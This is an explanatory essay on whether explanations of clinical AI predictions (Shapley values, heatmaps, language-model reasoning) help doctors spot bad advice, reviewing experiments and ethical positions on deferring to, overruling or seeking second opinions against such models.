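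## Does an explanation help a doctor tell good advice from bad?

Doctors often want to know why a model made a recommendation before they act on it, and developers can provide several kinds of explanation. In experiments, explanations have sometimes made people more willing to follow good advice but have done little to help them notice bad advice. Explanations written by a language model made medical students more likely to follow its advice even when that advice was wrong.

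### Kinds of explanation

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, an article for critical care doctors, distinguishes interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a more complex model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method.

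Many post-hoc explanations show *feature importance*, how much each input influenced the output. For the invented patient's predicted 40% risk of kidney injury, the screen might list urine output first and lactate second. For an X-ray, a heatmap colours the areas that influenced the model most. One common method, LIME, makes small changes to a patient's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the model only for patients very similar to that patient.

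Another kind of explanation shows similar past cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock-up of a tool for diagnosing strep throat from smartphone photographs. The mock-up showed some clinicians two earlier cases with the same prediction and two with the opposite one. Clinicians can judge whether the resemblance matters. In intensive care, though, two patients with similar records may differ in something that nobody recorded.

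A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, the kidney model might have predicted a risk below 20% if the woman's urine output had been twice as high. This doesn't mean that a drug to increase her urine output would protect her kidneys, because the explanation only describes how the model's prediction would change.

### What a Shapley value measures

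SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a widely used way of calculating feature importance. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the members and divides among them the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for a particular patient.

Suppose the kidney model used only lactate and urine output. To calculate Shapley values, the software needs the model's prediction for every combination of these inputs. When a combination omits an input, the software usually substitutes values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions.

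| Inputs the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12% |
| Lactate only | 20% |
| Urine output only | 24% |
| Both | 40% |

An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which it changes the prediction, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. With v for the prediction from a given set of inputs, the value for urine output is:

½[v(urine) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(lactate)] = ½(24 − 12) + ½(40 − 20) = 16 points

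The value for lactate is ½(20 − 12) + ½(40 − 24), or 12 points. The two inputs' values add up to the whole rise from the average prediction of 12% to this woman's 40%. A model with dozens of inputs has too many possible orders to try them all, so the software uses mathematical shortcuts or a sample of the orders.

The 16 points describe only the model's calculation. If her urine output is low because her catheter is blocked, its Shapley value is still 16 points. The values would also add up if the model were badly wrong about her. Applied to the pneumonia networks described earlier, the method could have correctly shown that asthma lowered their predicted risk of death, but a doctor who took this as a fact about the disease would have been dangerously misled.

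Shapley values don't even fully describe a model's calculation. Two other invented models can have the same Shapley values for a patient, although one adds up the risk from each input and the other raises its prediction only when both inputs are abnormal.

| | Model that adds risks | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% | 10% |
| Lactate only | 25% | 10% |
| Urine output only | 25% | 10% |
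| Both inputs | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value of each input | 15 points | 15 points |

Both models give the woman a 40% risk, with identical Shapley values. If the doctor finds the blocked catheter and disregards the urine output, the prediction should fall to 25% with one model and 10% with the other. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the doctor would treat her under the first model but not the second. The doctor would learn more by running the model again without the faulty reading than by reading the Shapley values.

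### Why doctors might need reasons

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* cites a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals either doubted that AI could be used reliably in ICU decisions or were unsure. This may be partly because doctors find it hard to take responsibility for a decision they cannot explain. A colleague who disagreed about the bolus could give a reason, and the two doctors could then argue about it.

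An explanation may also reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. The article describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. That association is real, but it would mislead doctors if the hospital's visiting habits changed. Researchers also found that some models for detecting Covid-19 on X-rays relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image.

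In both cases, researchers found the fault while studying the model itself. A doctor sees one explanation for one patient and has perhaps a minute to read it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Explanations can serve that purpose without settling a disagreement at the bedside.

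At the bedside, an explanation is most useful when it exposes a factual mistake. If the model that advised against the bolus showed its inputs, the doctor could see that the heart ultrasound was not among them, or that the latest lactate result was six hours old. But an unranked list of inputs with their times would show this just as well.

Supporters also hope that explanations will point doctors to causes they can treat. The article praises models that warn of critical illness and identify the factors behind each patient's prediction, so that doctors can focus on the ones they can change. Relying on these factors is risky, because an input that strongly influences the prediction, such as a high vasopressor dose, may not be a cause of the illness.

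Patients may want reasons too. According to the article, unexplained systems could weaken informed consent and create a new paternalism in which people assume that computers know best. But in research it cites, members of the public put accuracy ahead of explanation for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, though not for decisions in criminal justice. People who answer a general question about stroke care may feel differently when a doctor proposes to change their own treatment.

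### Why reasons might mislead

HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an argument by Babic and colleagues that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding". The black box still makes the prediction, and the explanation is a separate account of it. Doctors may believe they understand the model better when they have learned little about how it works.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors don't need to understand a model if it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Lithium has been used to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because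 patients may die when doctors reject the more accurate one.

The comparison with drugs is strongest for a model that has improved outcomes in randomised trials. Few intensive care models have, and accurate predictions on past records are a poor substitute for such trials. A model also differs from a drug because its advice varies from patient to patient. A trial might show that the advice was good on average without showing that it was good for people with liver failure. Drug trials have a similar weakness, but doctors can usually use what they know about a drug to guess which patients it might harm.

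London's supporters also point out that people are black boxes. An experienced doctor may admit a patient to intensive care on a hunch and invent the reasons afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a reason not to ban opaque systems altogether. But it doesn't show that doctors should be indifferent to reasons when they can get them. A doctor who is unsure of a colleague's hunch can ask whether the colleague noticed the ultrasound result.

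Hatherley and colleagues agree with the critics about post-hoc explanations. They object partly because an explanation describes how a system reached its output, whereas a doctor needs a justification, a reason to think the output is good. In their example, a model classes a breast scan as high risk. Even if the areas the model highlights seem relevant, a doctor who disagrees has little reason to accept the classification.

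*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the criticisms of explainable AI and defends it. This defence is compatible with the criticisms if explanations serve different purposes. Explanations could help developers look for faults in a model even if they gave a doctor little help with one patient.

### Models that doctors can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched a complex model exactly would be just as complex, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a doctor can follow its calculation directly.

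Critics reply that simpler models are less accurate. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that the difference is often minimal for the structured data that hospitals collect, such as laboratory results. But in two studies described earlier, simple models for circulatory failure and pneumonia ranked patients less accurately than complex ones. Neither comparison shows how accurate the best possible interpretable model could have been, but a hospital can't assume that an interpretable model would be as accurate as a complex one.

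Hatherley and colleagues argue that even a less accurate model might be better for patients. Suppose that doctors would prevent ten deaths per 1,000 patients if they always followed a black box, and eight if they always followed an interpretable model. If they followed the black box half the time and the interpretable model three-quarters of the time, they would prevent five deaths with the black box and six with the interpretable model. (The figures are invented, and assume that doctors don't choose which advice to follow according to its quality.)

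This argument depends on how doctors would behave, and they might instead learn to trust a black box with a good record. Some clinicians did so with the TREWS sepsis alerts, which none of those interviewed fully understood. Hatherley and colleagues' second argument, which doesn't depend on doctors' preferences, is that accurate predictions improve care only if doctors interpret them correctly, and a doctor who understands a model's output may use it better.

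According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, people using models that emphasise explainability seem less able to identify and correct major errors, perhaps because they have too much information to take in. An interpretable model lets doctors find a mistake, but only if they read it closely. The researchers who noticed the asthma rule were examining the model for this kind of problem.

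### Experiments with doses and scans

The Imperial College team tested feature importance in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients with sepsis, drawn from a set of 24 and shown on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with a simple account of the most influential inputs. The researchers then compared prescriptions for the same patient across these conditions.

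| Information shown | Change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed both doses significantly, but adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors didn't spend noticeably longer on cases with an explanation, averaging 83 seconds compared with 79 for the advice alone. They may have read the explanation quickly, or hardly at all. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reported that doctors in the later simulation did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe.

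Doctors rated how useful the explanations were at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice any more closely. So a hospital can't find out by asking its doctors whether explanations influence them.

The experiment had no correct doses to judge decisions against, so it couldn't show whether explanations improved them. A useful explanation might leave the average dose unchanged if it made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less. The researchers also tested only a basic kind of explanation. They suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded most of the doctors who were open to it, leaving little for an explanation to add.

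Scans are easier to study because researchers can check the diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. Only the gain from the predictions was statistically significant. The experiment was one of just eight studies (16% of those covered) that the review classed as having a low risk of bias.

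Another of the eight studies compared types of explanation among 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual images scored higher than two kinds of feature-importance explanation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, and doctors might respond differently.

Gomez and colleagues found that 121 telehealth providers diagnosed strep throat more accurately with AI than with the Centor score, a standard checklist of signs and symptoms. Everyone who used the AI also saw similar cases, the influence of each visible sign, or figures for how well the system performed. No group saw the predictions alone, so the study can't show how much this information contributed. The AI's predictions were always correct, so the providers had no errors to catch. They agreed with the AI more often than with the checklist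 but trusted it less, and they asked for more confirmatory tests.

### A model with an obvious fault

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial to test whether explanations could help clinicians spot a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written cases and chest X-rays to decide whether real patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

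The clinicians worked in 13 US states, and each saw six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned half the clinicians to see heatmaps as well. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

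| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64.0% |

With the biased models, clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than without AI. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive. The heatmaps accurately showed what the model had used, but many clinicians either didn't notice the problem or didn't see why it mattered.

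Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Heatmaps may be particularly poor at communicating, because a coloured patch doesn't show what the model detected there. A written warning that the prediction depended mainly on age might have worked better. Clinicians might also improve with training and with experience of the same model, which a short online survey could not provide. Still, if clinicians missed such a plain fault, they are unlikely to catch subtler ones from a similar display.

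Other research also suggests that explanations don't help people tell good advice from bad. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. It also cites an experiment outside medicine, in which explanations made advice more influential, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. People may be reassured when a system gives reasons, and not judge how good those reasons are.

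### Fluent reasons from a language model

A language model can write an explanation that reads like a colleague's. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such explanations on 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years. Each student answered 15 exam-style questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, each with one correct answer.

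The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and divided the points again. A random half saw only the advice, and the rest also saw several sentences of medical reasoning. The model was right about 73% of the time, while students had scored 62% on similar questions without it. The researchers measured accuracy as the average probability students gave to the correct drug.

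| | Advice without explanation | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call this the "AI Transparency Paradox". Because the AI was usually right, explanations improved overall accuracy by about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than 44% of the time.

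That calculation includes questions on which the student and the AI already agreed. The results look less favourable when split by the student's first answer.

| First answer | AI | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When the student and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, an explanation raised accuracy by about 14 points if the AI was right and lowered it by about 14 points if the student was. Explanations therefore helped overall in these disagreements only because the AI, which was more accurate than the students, was right in more than half of them. The same explanations would do more harm than good for a doctor who is more accurate than the AI.

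Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the way language models write. A human adviser who is unsure may hesitate or hedge, whereas a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. The researchers' mathematical model assumes that the explanations are equally convincing in both cases. They used how far the students changed their estimates to calculate how accurate the students must have believed the AI to be. With explanations, students acted as if the AI's accuracy was 88% in cases where it was right and 79% in cases where it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%, both still above its true accuracy, so most of the excess trust came from the advice itself.

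The effect also differed between students. In an exploratory analysis, explanations helped the more competent but less certain students by 3.6 points when the AI was right and harmed them by 12.4 points when it was wrong. At the AI's actual accuracy, they would have been slightly better off without explanations. Less competent students who were very sure of themselves benefited most, because the explanations persuaded them to give up wrong answers.

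Some students saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a probability, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy from 18.2% to 11.6%, and lowered the accuracy of students who saw a single recommendation from 10.4% to 7.3%. The researchers conclude that showing probabilities made the problem worse. But students who saw probabilities were still more accurate when the AI was wrong, with or without an explanation, possibly because the second answer was sometimes correct. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse than the other students.

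Exam questions differ from decisions in intensive care, where a doctor can examine the patient again and may never learn which treatment was best. Experienced doctors might also notice faulty reasoning that students missed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a more accurate model would give fewer wrong answers. However, if its explanations were also more convincing, doctors could be more likely to accept the wrong answers that remained.

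### When a good reason looks wrong

Several doctors in the 86-doctor experiment said the inputs in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. Such a mismatch can be a sign of a faulty model, but the researchers point out that one of AI's strengths is finding patterns in large datasets that people can't see. Doctors who accept only explanations that match what they already know can use a model to catch something they overlooked, but they can't learn anything new from it.

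How much a doctor should learn from a plausible explanation depends on how often wrong advice also comes with one. Suppose that, before reading the explanation, a doctor thinks the advice is equally likely to be right or wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | Explanations that partly reveal errors | Explanations that are always fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice with a plausible explanation | 80% | 95% |
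| Wrong advice with a plausible explanation | 40% | 95% |
| Chance that advice is right if its explanation is plausible | 67% | 50% |
| Chance that advice is right if its explanation is implausible | 25% | 50% |

In the left-hand column, a doctor who rejected advice with implausible explanations would reject 60 of 100 wrong pieces of advice and 20 of 100 right ones, so three out of four rejections would be correct. That is a reasonable policy on average, but the 20 would include most of the advice that relied on something medicine had not yet discovered. In the right-hand column, plausibility does not help the doctor tell right advice from wrong.

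The treatment reversals described earlier suggest how much harm this policy could do. Before the CAST trial, a model that advised against drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack would have seemed to contradict basic physiology, but following its advice would have saved lives.

Doctors can't solve the problem by accepting implausible advice, since much of it will be wrong. A hospital can at least check a prediction another way, by comparing it with what happens to patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* cites the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave and has no straightforward physiological explanation. Researchers can test whether its forecasts come true without knowing why they do, but they would need a trial to find out whether acting on the forecasts helps patients.

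A surprising explanation for a treatment recommendation is better seen as a hypothesis. If a model advised less fluid for patients with an unusual combination of blood results, researchers could test that rule in a trial. A doctor treating a patient tonight can't wait for the trial's result, so the explanation gives little reason to abandon a plan based on the patient's ultrasound scan.

### Evidence that could help more than reasons

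The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024) describes a review of whether a good clinical decision requires an explanation of the individual prediction. Doctors already act on many laboratory tests without knowing how the testing equipment works, because they know how often the results are right and what can make them wrong.

The equivalent for a model is evidence of how well it has performed on similar patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends that doctors ask whether researchers studied patients like theirs, how the developers defined the outcome, and what happens when the model is wrong. For the kidney model, it would be more useful to know that 38% of septic shock patients with a predicted risk of about 40% had developed the injury than that urine output accounted for 16 points. The doctors in the 86-doctor experiment also valued this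 kind of evidence, rating the importance of randomised trials for their use of an AI system at 3.3 out of 5 and of observational evidence at 3.0.

A model could also report how uncertain its estimate is. If the 40% came from 2,000 similar patients, of whom 800 developed kidney injury, the 95% confidence interval would be about 38% to 42%. If it came from only ten patients, of whom four developed the injury, the interval would be about 12% to 74%, and the doctor's 10% would be only just outside it. The doctor should give the same 40% prediction much less weight in the second case.

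Research on X-rays supports using uncertainty to decide whether to rely on the doctor or the model. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared doctors with a model for detecting ARDS. The model was often more accurate than doctors when they were unsure, but less accurate than them when its own confidence was low. Accuracy was highest, above that of the doctors or the model alone, when the model read each X-ray first and passed it to a doctor if uncertain. This approach doesn't transfer directly to fluid doses, because no one can check whether a model's confidence in a dose was justified.

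A model's confidence can also be misleading when a patient is unlike those in the training data, because the model may still give a precise estimate. A separate program could compare the patient's measurements with the training records and display a warning if few patients resembled her. The pneumonia data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, so such a program could flag a patient with a heart rate of 110.

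This kind of warning gives the doctor a specific reason to discount a prediction, which a ranking of inputs does not. Its threshold may be hard to set, since almost every intensive care patient is unusual in some way and doctors would soon ignore a warning that appeared for most of them. Experiments with doctors have mostly tested explanations, so there is little evidence on whether such warnings would improve decisions. The warnings would also miss errors that affect common types of patient. The pneumonia patients with asthma were well represented in the records, so a program looking for unfamiliar cases would not have flagged them.

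## Should the doctor defer, overrule or ask a colleague?

Some ethicists argue that a doctor should normally follow a system that performs better than doctors. Others want the doctor to make the final decision, or to bring in a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the system. On present evidence, none of these positions requires the invented patient's doctor to give up the fluid bolus. The ethicists' advice would differ for a model with a proven record, because they disagree about whether a good record is enough to act on.

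### A duty to follow a better system

Bjerring and Busch argue for deference in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They reason that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system outperformed the specialist in both respects, the specialist should treat it as an expert too. Doctors would then have a *prima facie* obligation to bring their verdicts into line with the system's, one that holds unless something more important outweighs it.

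Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, treat Bjerring and Busch's position as an example of what they call the deference approach, but the position is narrower than that label suggests. Bjerring and Busch assume a superior system for the sake of argument, and they admit that results from current systems are hard to reproduce and that developers don't have to publish their failures. They describe the systems as decision aids that do not bind doctors, and they allow that a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care, or practical know-how that nobody can encode, might excuse a doctor from following the system. Their main conclusion is a warning that a doctor who follows an opaque system can't share its reasons with the patient, so the duty to follow it conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together. They leave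 that conflict unresolved.

Pozzi and colleagues object that Bjerring and Busch still rank the doctor's know-how below the system's advice. If know-how only excuses a doctor for departing from the advice, the advice is still presumed to be better. The ultrasound scan showing that this woman's heart was poorly filled is evidence that the advice may be wrong for her, not just an excuse for departing from it.

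The duty does not yet apply to either of her models. In Leuven, doctors ranked patients by risk of kidney injury at least as well as the model did, and no trial has shown that a model chooses fluid doses better than doctors. Bjerring and Busch also assume that the system has more information than even an expert doctor. They mention an eye-disease study in which a deep-learning system made errors in 5.5% of referrals and the two best specialists in 6.7% and 6.8%. The clinicians came considerably closer to the system when they could use the patient's history and notes. In a footnote, Bjerring and Busch suggest that a junior doctor with less information might have a stronger obligation to follow the system. By the same reasoning, a doctor who has scanned the woman's heart has a weaker obligation than one advising by telephone from her blood results.

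Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, give a different reason to defer. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. As Pozzi and colleagues quote them, deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so following it would be like following a panel. But Grote and Berens also argue that such algorithms involve trade-offs, both in what doctors can know and in ethics. One drawback is that a doctor who doesn't know how the algorithm reached its answer will struggle to decide how much weight to give it.

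Comparing a model to a panel of experts makes sense when it learned from skin images that experts labelled, but not for the AI Clinician, which learned from what happened to patients after treatment rather than from expert opinions about the right dose. A model that did learn from experts would also repeat any mistake they shared. For example, one trained on expert advice about ventilators in the 1990s would probably have recommended breaths that were too large.

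### The right to overrule

The case for letting doctors overrule a model rests mainly on responsibility. A model can't answer to a patient or a family for what happened, so someone who can should make the decision. Pozzi and colleagues trace one version of this idea, *meaningful human control*, to debates about automated weapons. On that view, people should stay in control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association both advise that clinicians should be able to override AI systems. Overruling is also quick, and it protects the patient if the doctor has noticed a faulty input.

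*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that, when a doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment, 82.5% of the 833 students surveyed agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail. Only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should, and 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose. The students rated each option separately, so some agreed with more than one. Their answers show what they consider proper, but not which policy would be better for patients.

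The main objection to a right to overrule is that it doesn't specify when doctors should use it. Pozzi and colleagues quote one set of international guidelines under which people should be able to overrule predictions "when necessary", but the guidelines don't define "necessary". A doctor who has found a blocked catheter could use this right, but so could one who simply dislikes algorithms. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that nobody has documented similar incidents with medical AI, which may be because few researchers have looked for them.

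In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from the point that a model can improve on doctors' decisions only by contradicting them. They argue that doctors don't know how to use contradictory output, even when it could lead them to the right answer. They conclude that algorithms must change doctors' minds when the doctors are wrong, and suggest structured ways for doctors and algorithms to interact. But persuasiveness alone would be dangerous, since the language-model explanations described earlier changed medical students' minds about as effectively when the students had been right as when they had been wrong.

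Pozzi and colleagues also complain that the guidance leaves no room for a middle course. This seems unfair, because a doctor who may disregard a recommendation may also follow some or all of it. The right to overrule is therefore compatible with a duty to follow a superior system. It determines who decides about the woman's bolus, but the doctor still needs another way to work out what to do.

### A second human opinion

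Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Under this rule, a doctor can go ahead if an autonomous diagnostic system confirms their diagnosis, but must ask another doctor if the system contradicts it.

They argue that when two doctors disagree, each can explain how they weighed the evidence, and either may persuade the other. A model can't be persuaded, and its output comes without such an explanation. The doctor in charge can therefore neither justify accepting the model's diagnosis nor show what is wrong with it. With a second doctor, they can discuss their reasons, and the decision is made by people who can take responsibility for it.

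Kempt and Nagel compare the model to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the first doctor could not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis. That seems right, but ignoring the diagnosis would be just as odd. A sensible doctor would probably look for what the colleague might have noticed, and might order another test. A good record therefore seems to count for something even without reasons, though it may not settle the diagnosis.

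The rule was designed for diagnosis and is harder to apply to urgent treatment. Pozzi and colleagues object that finding another doctor takes time and that the second doctor may propose yet another treatment. The objection about time is weaker in a busy teaching hospital, where a colleague may be two beds away, than at night, when there may be nobody to ask. The woman's doctor could also start the bolus, phone a colleague and stop the infusion early if persuaded. The worry about a third plan is realistic, since doctors in the Imperial College simulation prescribed widely different amounts for the same patients.

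A second doctor may also share the first one's mistake. Two doctors trained in the same hospital may favour fluid for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their opinions independently. When a whole profession is wrong, as it was about drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, asking a third or fourth colleague is unlikely to help.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object to the other half of the rule, which lets the doctor proceed when the model agrees. They argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, because doctor and model may agree by coincidence or for different reasons, and both may be wrong. A second doctor would then have to review every case, and the model would slow diagnosis instead of speeding it up. Pozzi and colleagues add that agreement can strengthen a doctor's mistaken belief, which Rosenbacke and colleagues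 (2025) call "false confirmation".

In the earlier invented example, the doctor was right for 80% of patients, the model for 85%, and both for 75%. If a yes-or-no question is asked about each of 1,000 patients, the doctor's errors divide as follows.

| | Patients | Doctor's errors | Share of cases in which the doctor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model agree | 850 | 100 | 12% |
| Doctor and model disagree | 150 | 100 | 67% |

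Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement is not safe, because half of the doctor's errors occur when the model agrees. But a colleague who reviewed only the disagreements would find an error in two of every three cases, compared with about one in every eight or nine among the agreements. Kempt and Nagel's rule is therefore a good use of colleagues' time when they have little of it. The rule becomes harmful if doctors treat the model's agreement as proof that they are right.

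The rule also works only if the doctor forms an opinion first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn that a doctor could look at the machine's diagnosis and then fit their own to it. They suggest systems that respond only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis. They also accept that their rule gives up some of the technology's speed and assumes that experts are available.

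### Trusting a reliable system without its reasons

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque output if the system that produced it is reliable. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. It belongs to a family of theories on which a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain that process. For example, people rely on their eyesight without knowing how the retina works.

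Durán and Jongsma argue that demanding transparency only moves the problem. Suppose a second program explains how a black box classified a mole. The doctor now needs a reason to believe that the explanation matches what the black box did, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a strong argument against relying on post-hoc explanations, but it has less force against an interpretable model, which needs no second program.

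In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) judges a model's reliability by indicators from outside its inner workings, including formal methods, and notes that most accounts still look for justification in transparency. Mishra also argues, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, that doctors can rely on deep-learning models responsibly without explanations.

Reliabilism sets quite a demanding standard for believing that the woman's risk of kidney injury is 40%. The hospital would need to show that about 40% of similar patients with that prediction developed the injury, which a high AUROC would not establish. Deciding which patients count as similar is an instance of what philosophers call the *generality problem*. The model might be reliable for intensive care patients overall, less reliable for those in septic shock, and even less reliable for those whose doctors expect no injury. She belongs to all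 three groups, and reliabilism doesn't determine which one matters. The narrowest group with enough patients to measure is usually the most informative for a doctor deciding about a disagreement.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing an output from acting on it. They call justified knowledge from a reliable system "necessary but not sufficient" to justify a doctor in acting, so doctors still have to deliberate. The woman's doctor might reasonably accept a 40% risk of kidney injury and keep the antibiotic that could damage her kidneys, because it works better against her pneumonia. But the doctor isn't yet justified in even believing that withholding fluid is best for her, because nobody has shown that this advice is reliable.

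### Does a model's word replace the doctor's evidence?

These positions differ partly over what an authority is. The philosopher Arnon Keren, whose definition Pozzi and colleagues quote, holds that an authority's word adds to a listener's evidence and also gives the listener a reason to disregard other evidence on the question. Linda Zagzebski, another philosopher, has defended a similar view. The alternative is to treat an expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence and weigh it with the rest.

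A doctor who can't reliably pick out a model's mistakes can be right more often by following it every time, even when their own evidence points the other way. Suppose a model has already used everything the doctor knows and is right about 90 of 100 patients. If the doctor overrules it for ten of them, and it was right about seven of those ten, the doctor corrects three errors but introduces seven, so the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 86.

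That argument fails if the doctor has evidence the model didn't use, because even a very good model's output can't replace that evidence. The doctor's choice can therefore differ from fact to fact. If the kidney model used the woman's lactate, its output could replace the doctor's own interpretation of that result, but not the discovery of a blocked catheter. With an unexplained model, the doctor may need a list of its inputs to tell which evidence it used.

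Philosophers have also debated what to do when two equally good judges disagree. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes Grote and Berens's definition of a peer disagreement as one between two people equally competent in the relevant activity. On the *equal-weight view*, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a simple way to treat a model as a peer, which is to add its probabilities to the doctor's and rescale the results so they sum to 100%. For this woman's kidney risk, that gives 25%, halfway between 10% and 40%.

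Kempt and Nagel deny that a model can be a peer, because peers give reasons and respond to them. Pozzi and colleagues add that philosophers usually define peers by qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias, which are hard to apply to a machine. These are good grounds for not treating the model as a colleague in a discussion. But we can test whether a model is as accurate as a doctor without any discussion, and a thermometer's reading is evidence even though it comes without reasons. Kempt and Nagel reject the suggestion that a conflicting output is simply contradictory evidence, because doctors treat second opinions as the judgements of equals. That difference explains why a model can't do everything a colleague does, but it gives the doctor no reason to ignore the output.

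Giving the two estimates equal weight would suit the woman's case only if the doctor and the model were about equally accurate and had used the same evidence. Otherwise, the doctor should weight the estimates as described earlier.

### Evidence, weight and values

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response to a disagreement depends on its source, and that looking for an authority to settle it is a mistake. Their example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of gut bleeding and chronic kidney disease. A hypothetical system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs. The doctor takes into account that the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, but the system does not. Both recommendations are cautious, but the system's is meant to reduce the risk from the clot and the doctor's the risk of bleeding.

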